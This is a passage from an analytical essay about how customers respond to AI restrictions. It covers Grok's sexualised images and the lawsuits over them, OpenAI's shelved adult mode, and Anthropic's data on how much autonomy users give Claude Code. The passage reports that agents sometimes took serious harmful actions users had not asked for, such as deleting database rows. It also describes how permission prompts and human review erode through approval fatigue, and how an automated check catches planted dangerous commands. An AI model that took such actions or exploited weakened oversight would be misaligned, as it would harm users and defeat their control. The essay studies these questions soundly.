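Some conclusions hold despite this problem. A chatbot sold as less restricted can attract more than a million daily users. Apptopia's figure of 2 million daily users for Meta AI, at an 18% share, implies a US market of about 11 million people a day, so Grok had roughly 1.7 million at its peak and about a million by June. Public outrage over what other people did with Grok didn't drive its users away at once. That is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument when the harm falls mainly on strangers. Looser restrictions also didn't stop Grok from losing users once a strong rival appeared.

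Market shares also don't show differences between groups of customers. In Pew Research Center's survey, 11% of men and 4% of women used Grok. Men reported using most of these products more than women did. The gap was nine points for both Gemini and Copilot, and 9% of men and 4% of women used Claude. Grok's gap therefore doesn't by itself show that women avoided it because of a scandal in which most of the victims were women.

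### What the images cost xAI

Within days, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and on January 12 Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation into X. It is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, prevented people from seeing illegal images and quickly removed them. On January 15 X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open. Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, written in November, still lists the investigation among the company's legal problems and mentions no outcome.

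Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw, or to have the site blocked in Britain. But by January it had issued only six fines under the Act, and the first to reach £1 million went to a pornography company. A vendor judging the risk by past fines would have thought it small.

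Ofcom's investigation concerns X, and in January the regulator was still deciding whether xAI itself had a case to answer. X gave Grok its audience and showed its worst output publicly, under the victims' own photographs, and the Act plainly covers X. The same images would have been harder to detect if a chatbot had made them in private conversations.

In the largest US cases, filed on November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI), under their states' consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. It says most major developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images. It also cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume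 good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage.

AP also reports Virginia's argument that xAI's decision to limit image generation to paying users didn't stop people from making the images and "simply made that generation profitable". If Virginia can prove that, the case would be unusually direct evidence of a vendor earning money from weak restrictions. For now these are allegations by prosecutors, who have to persuade a court and so had good reason to describe xAI's motives in the worst light.

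SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that Grok has no place for sexual content involving minors, which it called abhorrent, or for explicit images of real people made without their consent. It said it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it removes accounts and notifies the police. X's safety team said people who made such images had deliberately broken its rules. The company has sued one of its users over such images.

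Virginia's case depends on treating victims as customers. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, says that the company misled millions of Virginians with X accounts about the safety of their images, and that he is acting for them. People who appear in fake nudes usually have no contract with the vendor and little power over its revenue. Many of these victims used X themselves, which gives a state a way to hold the vendor liable for harm that its paying users willingly caused.

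### OpenAI's looser rules and ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI, a much larger vendor, also moved towards fewer refusals, though not for sexual content. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The new version emphasised intellectual freedom and allowed models to discuss any idea, however controversial, unless doing so causes significant harm. Models should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda, but still refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

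The revision kept a general ban on erotica outside contexts such as fiction, history and science. But OpenAI said many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring one while ruling out sexual deepfakes. This is evidence of demand, but only among people who commented on a policy document. It's also hard to find any effect of the revision on sales. ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell by almost 24 percentage points over the following year, mostly because Gemini and Grok were growing faster.

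OpenAI announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025, three months after xAI introduced Ani. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented it as a way to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch it in December, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons.

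Some of the difficulties were technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on sexual material also generated illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, so loosening one restriction weakened others that OpenAI wanted to keep.

The age check was another obstacle. OpenAI meant to predict each user's age from their behaviour instead of asking everyone for identification. Its tests found errors for about one user in ten, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports an error rate of more than 10%. On a service with 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, a check that was wrong about 10% of each group would let in 1 million minors and shut out 9 million adults. A stricter check would keep out more minors but also turn away more of the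 adults who were supposed to pay for the feature.

OpenAI's advisers worried that users would form unhealthy attachments to a sexual chatbot, and the company already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Some staff doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission.

Investors may have decided the outcome. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios adds that the Grok scandal had alarmed them, particularly because users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent after xAI issued a fix. xAI's looser product therefore probably led OpenAI to be stricter. In the race models, a vendor that cuts its precautions puts pressure on rivals to do the same, but a vendor can also cancel its own product after seeing a rival's go badly.

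xAI and OpenAI also stood to lose different amounts. In the two-vendor example, relaxing restrictions for everyone pays only if business customers bring in little profit. OpenAI was courting large companies, while the Wall Street Journal reported that Grok lagged far behind in corporate adoption. A sexual scandal would therefore have threatened more of OpenAI's revenue. The causation may run the other way too, since some companies may have avoided Grok because of what it allowed.

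Nobody knows how many people would have paid for adult mode, and the investors' low estimate was a forecast. Axios gives some reasons to think demand is large. It reports that about one in five American adults has chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, and that the most popular pornography site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, nearly three times as many as Netflix. But page views on a free site are weak evidence of what people would pay for a chatbot.

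The same article repeats a well-known story that the VHS video format beat Betamax partly because Sony restricted adult films on Betamax. But VHS tapes also recorded for longer. Permissiveness was one of several differences between the formats, and VHS's sales, like Grok's market share, can't show which of them mattered.

### Role-play with open-weight models

If the largest vendors won't sell explicit chatbots, customers can turn to smaller companies and open-weight models. Tracey Follows, a futurist quoted by Axios, expects specialised companies to take over this market. Professional users already use open-weight models for some work that other models refuse, and there is evidence of a similar pattern in entertainment.

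*State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many vendors' models, so it can compare how people use each one. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025, and more than half of their use was role-play, in which the model takes on a character, for example in a game or a story. The study suggests that open-weight models do well in role-play because content filters constrain them less.

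This is better evidence than Grok's share in one respect, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models and nobody is promoting one model to them through a social network. But open-weight models are also cheap and role-play uses a lot of text, so price may explain much of the pattern. Many role-play requests are also for adventures and other fiction that a strict model would accept.

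Counting tokens also overstates the popularity of role-play, because a model usually has to reread the conversation so far to write each reply. In a session of 50 exchanges that each add 200 tokens, the model processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 255,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for 50 unrelated questions of the same length. One player could therefore count for as much as 25 people who each asked 50 unrelated questions, unless the software shortens the earlier text.

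Role-play doesn't require an unrestricted product. Character.ai, a service built around conversations with invented characters, has long blocked explicit sexual content. In Pew's survey, 7% of American adults under 30 said they used it, and 9% said they used Grok.

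## Usage data on how much autonomy people give agents

Grok's market share doesn't show how much its looser restrictions matter, because everything else about the product affects it too. The evidence on autonomy is clearer because users choose how much to allow when they start work with an agent, and the vendor can record the choice. Most of the published data comes from Anthropic and covers Claude Code, so it mainly describes programmers. Anthropic chose what to measure and publish, and it earns more when its agents run longer for customers who pay by use.

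### How habits change with experience

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%.

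Growing trust is probably not the only explanation for the rise in auto-approve. Anthropic notes that under the old default, users had to configure auto-approve themselves, so part of the rise may come from people eventually changing the setting. People who had bad experiences with Claude Code are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group contains a larger share of people the product suited.

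Anthropic also measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when Claude Code begins work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed. After mid-January it fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more routine work.

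One turn in a thousand is weak evidence of what customers want. The median user still let Claude Code work for less than a minute at a time, although that figure includes many beginners.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this estimate isn't directly comparable to the length of a turn, because METR measures how hard a task is for a person and turn length measures how long the model runs. At a 50% success rate, the model would also fail about half of these tasks, so a user who checks its work every few minutes may be right to do so.

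Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users build the product, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with about 10 sessions. It seems odd that the same people would approve everything in advance and then interrupt more often.

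Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A user who approves each action can stop a mistake by rejecting the permission prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. With auto-approve on, the user has to watch the work and interrupt it, so someone who supervises as closely as before will interrupt more.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether this accounts for the whole rise. Let *m* be the interruption rate in sessions with manual approval and *a* the rate in sessions with auto-approve. If sessions of both kinds have similar numbers of turns, and neither rate changes with experience, then

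0.8 × *m* + 0.2 × *a* = 5% for new users, and

0.6 × *m* + 0.4 × *a* = 9% for experienced users.

The solution is that users would have to interrupt 21% of their auto-approved turns (*a*) and 1% of the others (*m*). That gap seems too wide, so something else probably contributes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users know better when to step in and may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

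People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%).

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers differently, with a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without an interruption. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user message sets off about ten actions on average, so nine interruptions in 100 turns is about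 nine in 1,000 actions. These interruptions show that some people are watching, but not how much they miss.

The same research covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In the average session, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

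People who knew the subject well delegated more per message. An expert's message set off about 12 actions, and a novice's about five. Much of that gap comes from other differences in the tasks and the people. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and several other factors, each step up a five-point scale of expertise added 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a raw difference of 140%. Expert sessions were also more than twice as likely to succeed on Anthropic's strictest measure. Customers who can say exactly what to build therefore get more out of an agent that works alone, and have good reason to want autonomy.

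Human involvement looked more common outside Claude Code. In a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that run on Anthropic's models, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Involvement fell from 87% for the simplest goals to 67% for the most complex. Claude classified these actions too, and manual checks found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits. However, they don't count any later review by Anthropic's customers.

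Software engineering made up nearly half of those actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works. Checking a legal brief may take nearly as much expertise as writing it, so Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

### What permission prompts catch

By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that permission prompts gave little protection, and it used this to argue for auto mode, the automated check that replaces most of them. Its main evidence was that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. This fits the division of labour in its earlier research, since a plan determines what gets built and a prompt usually concerns one routine step. A plan can also be wrong in many more ways than a routine command, so part of the gap exists because plans more often gave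 users something to object to.

Many users had already turned off some or all permission prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a command at least once. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were much broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

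The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who use Claude Code all day are counted many times. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping checks is much less dangerous. Even so, the figure means that permission prompts were leading many heavy users to choose a mode with almost no supervision.

Anthropic then tested how well people use permission prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. Two of the table's four inner counts are calculated from the totals that Anthropic published.

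| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Adding a human check on top of auto mode would have caught only six more commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, only slightly more often than ordinary users reject prompts of any kind.

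The testers had no reason to care about the files at risk. A programmer responsible for a company's live database might read more carefully, so 13.6% is probably too low for that kind of work. The drop from 17% to 5% is more reliable because all the testers worked under the same conditions.

This experiment didn't measure false alarms, which matter because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100%. The payroll software company Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified, though Anthropic presents it as a sign that the check works without getting in the way.

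Greater autonomy also gives an agent more chances to do damage. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than with the testers. If the 89% figure holds up outside the experiment, a moderate increase in the amount of work wouldn't cancel out the improvement.

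Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade any harm and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These sessions weren't a random sample, and users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, reports that some users go back to manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks each action by hand when Claude is changing the company's live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the approval prompts work well.

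### Whether autonomy makes people more productive

Anthropic also says that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague can review). This apparently compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't, so part of the difference probably existed before anyone switched. Keen users try new features first, and engineers with many small, routine changes to make gain more from a mode that removes prompts.

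In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year using AI tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code, and put no limit on spending. Even before they adopted the tools, early adopters had been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues.

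By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as the 21.2 of early 2025. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output. In simplified form, their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of that month + *β* × (uses AI this month) + *γ* × log(1 + lines written with AI so far).

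The month effect removes anything that changed for the whole company at once, such as pressure from the target or the release of a better model. The remaining gain is 0.11 from using AI at all and about 0.27 from accumulated use, or 0.38 in total. Since exp(0.38) is 1.46, AI use accounts for a 46% increase, less than half of the raw 109%. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

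The research covers AI tools in general and doesn't isolate auto mode, so it can't be used to confirm or refute Anthropic's 25% figure. However, outside researchers conducted it using the company's own records, and correcting for self-selection and company-wide trends cut a large initial figure by more than half.

It also shows how much revenue longer runs can bring a vendor. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company kept paying, which is much stronger evidence of demand than a survey answer. But it had set a target to meet and no spending limit for the tools, and few customers spend that freely.

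### Less human review after the work

Supervision also happens after an agent has finished, when a colleague reviews the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that the company attributed to AI went from almost none to about 90%.

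| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. This looks like approval fatigue again, this time among people checking finished work. The company wanted more output, and human review shrank because reviewers ran out of time.

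The company saw no obvious harm from this. The share of pull requests that were later undone fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A customer who sees a faster team and no accidents has little reason to ask for more supervision, even if hidden problems are building up.

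Open-source projects show the same tendency, but less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and that rate stayed steady. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by pull request, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for most of it. For the group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, and it later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review.

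### New defaults and rival products

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code to Team customers first, in March 2026, as a research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). An administrator had to approve it before they could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In June, Anthropic (2026) added it for companies that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but they had to switch it on. In August, it became the default for individuals and small teams.

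Claude Code soon had the same default mode for small and large customers. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 lists auto mode as the default on every plan, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283 onwards. Anthropic's changelog lists later versions by October 3, so large customers kept the old default for at most about seven weeks longer than small ones.

Organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American law on medical records, still start in manual mode, though their staff can switch to auto mode. Administrators of any organisation can turn auto mode off. In recent versions, scripts that run unattended also start in manual mode. Their actions that need approval fail unless the developer has set up a way to approve them.

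Anthropic is repeating the same sequence in its other apps. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of them for individuals and small teams the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

These changes are weak evidence of what large companies prefer, because the vendor made them. The proportion of administrators who turned auto mode off would be a better measure. The new default also makes later usage data less informative. Before August, users in auto mode had chosen it, but now many will be in it because they never changed a setting.

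OpenAI offers a similar choice in its coding agent, Codex, which has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested them alongside Anthropic's auto mode and its mode that skips checks. The fact that both companies offer both options suggests that customers want both, or at least that neither company wanted to be without either.

OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps, was part of a wave of open-source personal agents in early 2026. Its spread suggests that some people want an agent that has access to their daily lives and isn't tied to a vendor's subscription. Its spread is much weaker evidence about autonomy than Claude Code users' settings, because someone can install an agent out of curiosity and give it very few permissions.

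### Less supervision or fewer interruptions

Users who turn off permission prompts may want less supervision of the agent, or they may want the same protection with fewer interruptions. A vendor gains by removing checks in the first case, but in the second it gains by building a better check that works in the background.

The customers in Vorwerck's interviews mostly wanted the second. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started building a substitute. His program sent each action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and forwarded the sensitive ones to a person. His colleagues hated approving prompts, but Nuro couldn't skip the checks because of security and legal concerns. He dropped the project when auto mode arrived, and now often runs three or four sessions at once.

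Zhou still reviews Claude's actions himself when they affect other teams. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence, but their reservations are more credible because Anthropic had no reason to invent them.

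Recent changes to Claude Code also suggest that some customers want fewer permission prompts without looser limits. In the autumn, Anthropic added a setting that refuses any action that would have needed a prompt and lets the agent continue with its other work. Another setting stops Claude's file-editing tools from changing files outside the project's folders in every mode, including the one that skips checks.

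Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He points out that auto mode still let 11% of the planted commands through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm, which would make approving each action less important.

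Other evidence points towards less supervision. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied approved more work without comment, and nobody stopped them. A quarter of Claude Code sessions started without permission checks, even though Team customers had been able to use auto mode since March. Auto mode removes permission prompts and, according to Anthropic's documentation, also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

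In February, Anthropic described Claude Code's clarifying questions as an important kind of oversight. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Some of that increase probably comes from questions it no longer asks, so users who would have wanted to choose the approach lose that chance.

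This evidence partly supports both accounts of competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to give a system more power after it has done well with less, and experienced users do switch to auto-approve gradually and continue to step in. Hendrycks expects people to stop checking once nothing has gone wrong for a while, which is close to what happened among the reviewers. Habits may also differ by task. People seem to keep control of decisions about what to build, actions that affect colleagues and changes to live systems, and to hand over the rest quickly.

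Data on sessions without permission checks after August 2026 would help to separate the two explanations. Until then, customers paid for the extra tokens that auto mode used, which gave some of them a reason to choose the mode without any check. Anthropic dropped that charge for individual and Team subscribers when it announced the new default. A sharp fall from 25% since then would suggest that most of those users wanted fewer interruptions, while a steady share would suggest that many of them object to the check itself.

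## Surveys, spending and contracts of business and government buyers

Programmers choose their own settings, but in most companies someone else chooses and pays the vendor. Surveys and payment records show how much AI these buyers use and whose models they pay for, but little about restrictions on those models. A contract can require or forbid a restriction, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over such a contract.

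### What companies report about agents

McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI, surveys companies about AI every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

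The survey ran online in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses, 595 of them from the large organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. With 595 people, chance alone could move the 40% by about four points either way, so the rise is probably real. But 654 of the 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI were C-level executives, who may not know how closely their staff supervise an agent.

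The 40% figure for large companies includes any that are scaling agents in at least one business function. No single function came near 40%. Across all respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey defines agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps autonomously, whether or not a person approves each step. The figure is therefore little evidence of how much autonomy the agents have.

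Thirty-seven percent of all respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit) to AI, compared with 39% in the previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), a difference small enough to be chance. Even so, 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year. Large companies, like the software company that He and colleagues studied, are buying agents faster than they can show a return on them.

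Ninety-two respondents, about 6%, attributed 5% or more of EBIT to AI and called its value significant. In most business functions, their companies were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents. These companies were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. Heavier use of agents went together with tighter control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a company with more agents also has more to control, and people who report success with their own projects aren't neutral judges of what caused it.

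In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still more than a year away. Only the last reason concerns restrictions, so many cancellations wouldn't by themselves show that agents had too much autonomy.

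McKinsey's figures fit Gartner's worries about cost and value better than they fit Gartner's headline number. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about a tenth said the same of agents. But large companies weren't abandoning agents. The share with no agents fell from 30% to 27% in a year, and the share still experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33% as more of them reached scale. This doesn't refute Gartner's number, because a company can cancel four projects out of ten and still count as scaling agents.

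Buyers say safety is among their main reasons for choosing a model. In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes, organisations moving to a new model most commonly cited security and safety (46%), then price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The four answers are too close for the order to mean much. "Security and safety" also combines at least two concerns. A bank that doesn't want its data to leak may not care whether the model refuses to discuss explosives, and may dislike refusals as much as anyone.

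### Which vendors businesses pay

The claim that Anthropic leads among businesses often relies on surveys by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports a survey of 150 technical leaders at AI start-ups and large companies. By its count, OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic reached 32% and Google 20%. Menlo Ventures notes that these are shares of AI use in companies' working products, not of spending.

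A rival investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), found the opposite order. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that OpenAI took about 56% of the surveyed companies' spending on models. The Decoder points out that a16z invests in OpenAI and that the survey covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

Menlo and a16z each found that the company it had invested in was ahead. This could happen without dishonesty, because Menlo included start-ups, many of which build coding products, while a16z asked only large companies, where OpenAI had a long head start. A company can also send most of its requests to one vendor and still pay more to another under an older contract.

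Unlike surveys, payment records don't depend on what executives remember. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes an index of how many of its US customers pay each AI vendor. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the index for the first time (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). The index counts a company that pays for one subscription the same as one that spends millions, and it leaves out most of the world (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*).

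| Source | What it measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Publisher's interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Share of AI use in companies' working products | 25% | 32% | Invests in Anthropic |
| a16z | Large companies with the vendor's models in production | 78% | 44% | Invests in OpenAI |
| The Decoder, on the a16z survey | Share of spending on models that executives expected in 2026 | 53% | 18% | Invests in OpenAI (a16z) |
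| Axios, on Ramp's index for April 2026 | US businesses on Ramp that paid the vendor | 32.3% | 34.4% | Sells expense software (Ramp) |

All of these sources show Anthropic gaining on OpenAI, whatever stake they have in the result. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put Anthropic at 43.8% of businesses in August 2026.

*Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, found early in 2026 that 16% of businesses paid both vendors, twice the share a year earlier. Kharazian suggests that different teams may prefer different models, or that companies may be trying Anthropic as a second vendor before they settle on one. In either case, these companies would resemble the hypothetical security team that kept a second model for the tasks its first one refused, though Kharazian doesn't mention refusals as a reason.

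### Caution or coding

Anthropic has marketed itself as the safety-minded vendor, so its success with businesses could mean that buyers reward caution. But businesses could also have chosen its models because they were better, particularly at writing code, and put up with the restrictions.

The timing of Anthropic's gains suggests that model performance drove them more than safety did. In Menlo's 2024 survey, where buyers put security and safety first, Anthropic's share had doubled from 12% to 24%. Menlo explained that some companies had left OpenAI's GPT-4 once Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model available. In its 2025 announcement, Menlo concluded that companies chose vendors on performance. Menlo owns part of Anthropic and would gain from either explanation, so its preference for performance carries some weight.

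The pattern across industries is less clear. Kharazian's *What drives AI adoption?* compares the shares of businesses that paid each vendor. Anthropic led OpenAI among companies backed by venture capital (66% to 59%) and in the information sector (63% to 54%), finance (52% to 46%) and professional services (47% to 44%). OpenAI led in every other sector. Start-ups and software companies employ many programmers and have few regulators to satisfy, so the coding explanation fits them better. Finance is heavily regulated, and its compliance departments might well prefer a cautious vendor, but banks and trading firms also write a lot of software.

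The a16z survey found that Anthropic's gains in large companies were striking even excluding coding start-ups. This weakens the idea that a few coding products inflated Anthropic's numbers, but engineers inside large companies may still have chosen Claude for their own code.

Fable 5, which has unusually strict filters, is a partial test of whether caution attracts business buyers. Ramp described business adoption of Fable 5 as mediocre, and in the same update reported that Anthropic had widened its lead over OpenAI. If caution were the main attraction, the most restricted model should have sold well. But Fable 5 also cost twice as much as the Opus models, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds that many businesses are sensitive to the price of the best models. Buyers who stayed with Opus may have been avoiding the price, the filters or both.

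None of these data sets separates a model's ability from its vendor's caution, and for some buyers the two overlap. A company that chooses Claude because its code breaks less often is paying for reliability, not refusals, and reliability is the kind of caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward. On the evidence so far, Anthropic's growth among businesses comes mostly from better models, and its reputation for safety may have helped with some regulated customers.

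### The Pentagon's demand

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, openly objected to restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

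Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person's decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

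Government users had also run into ordinary refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The agency had a legitimate need and got fewer refusals without a public dispute, much as security professionals later did through verified access.

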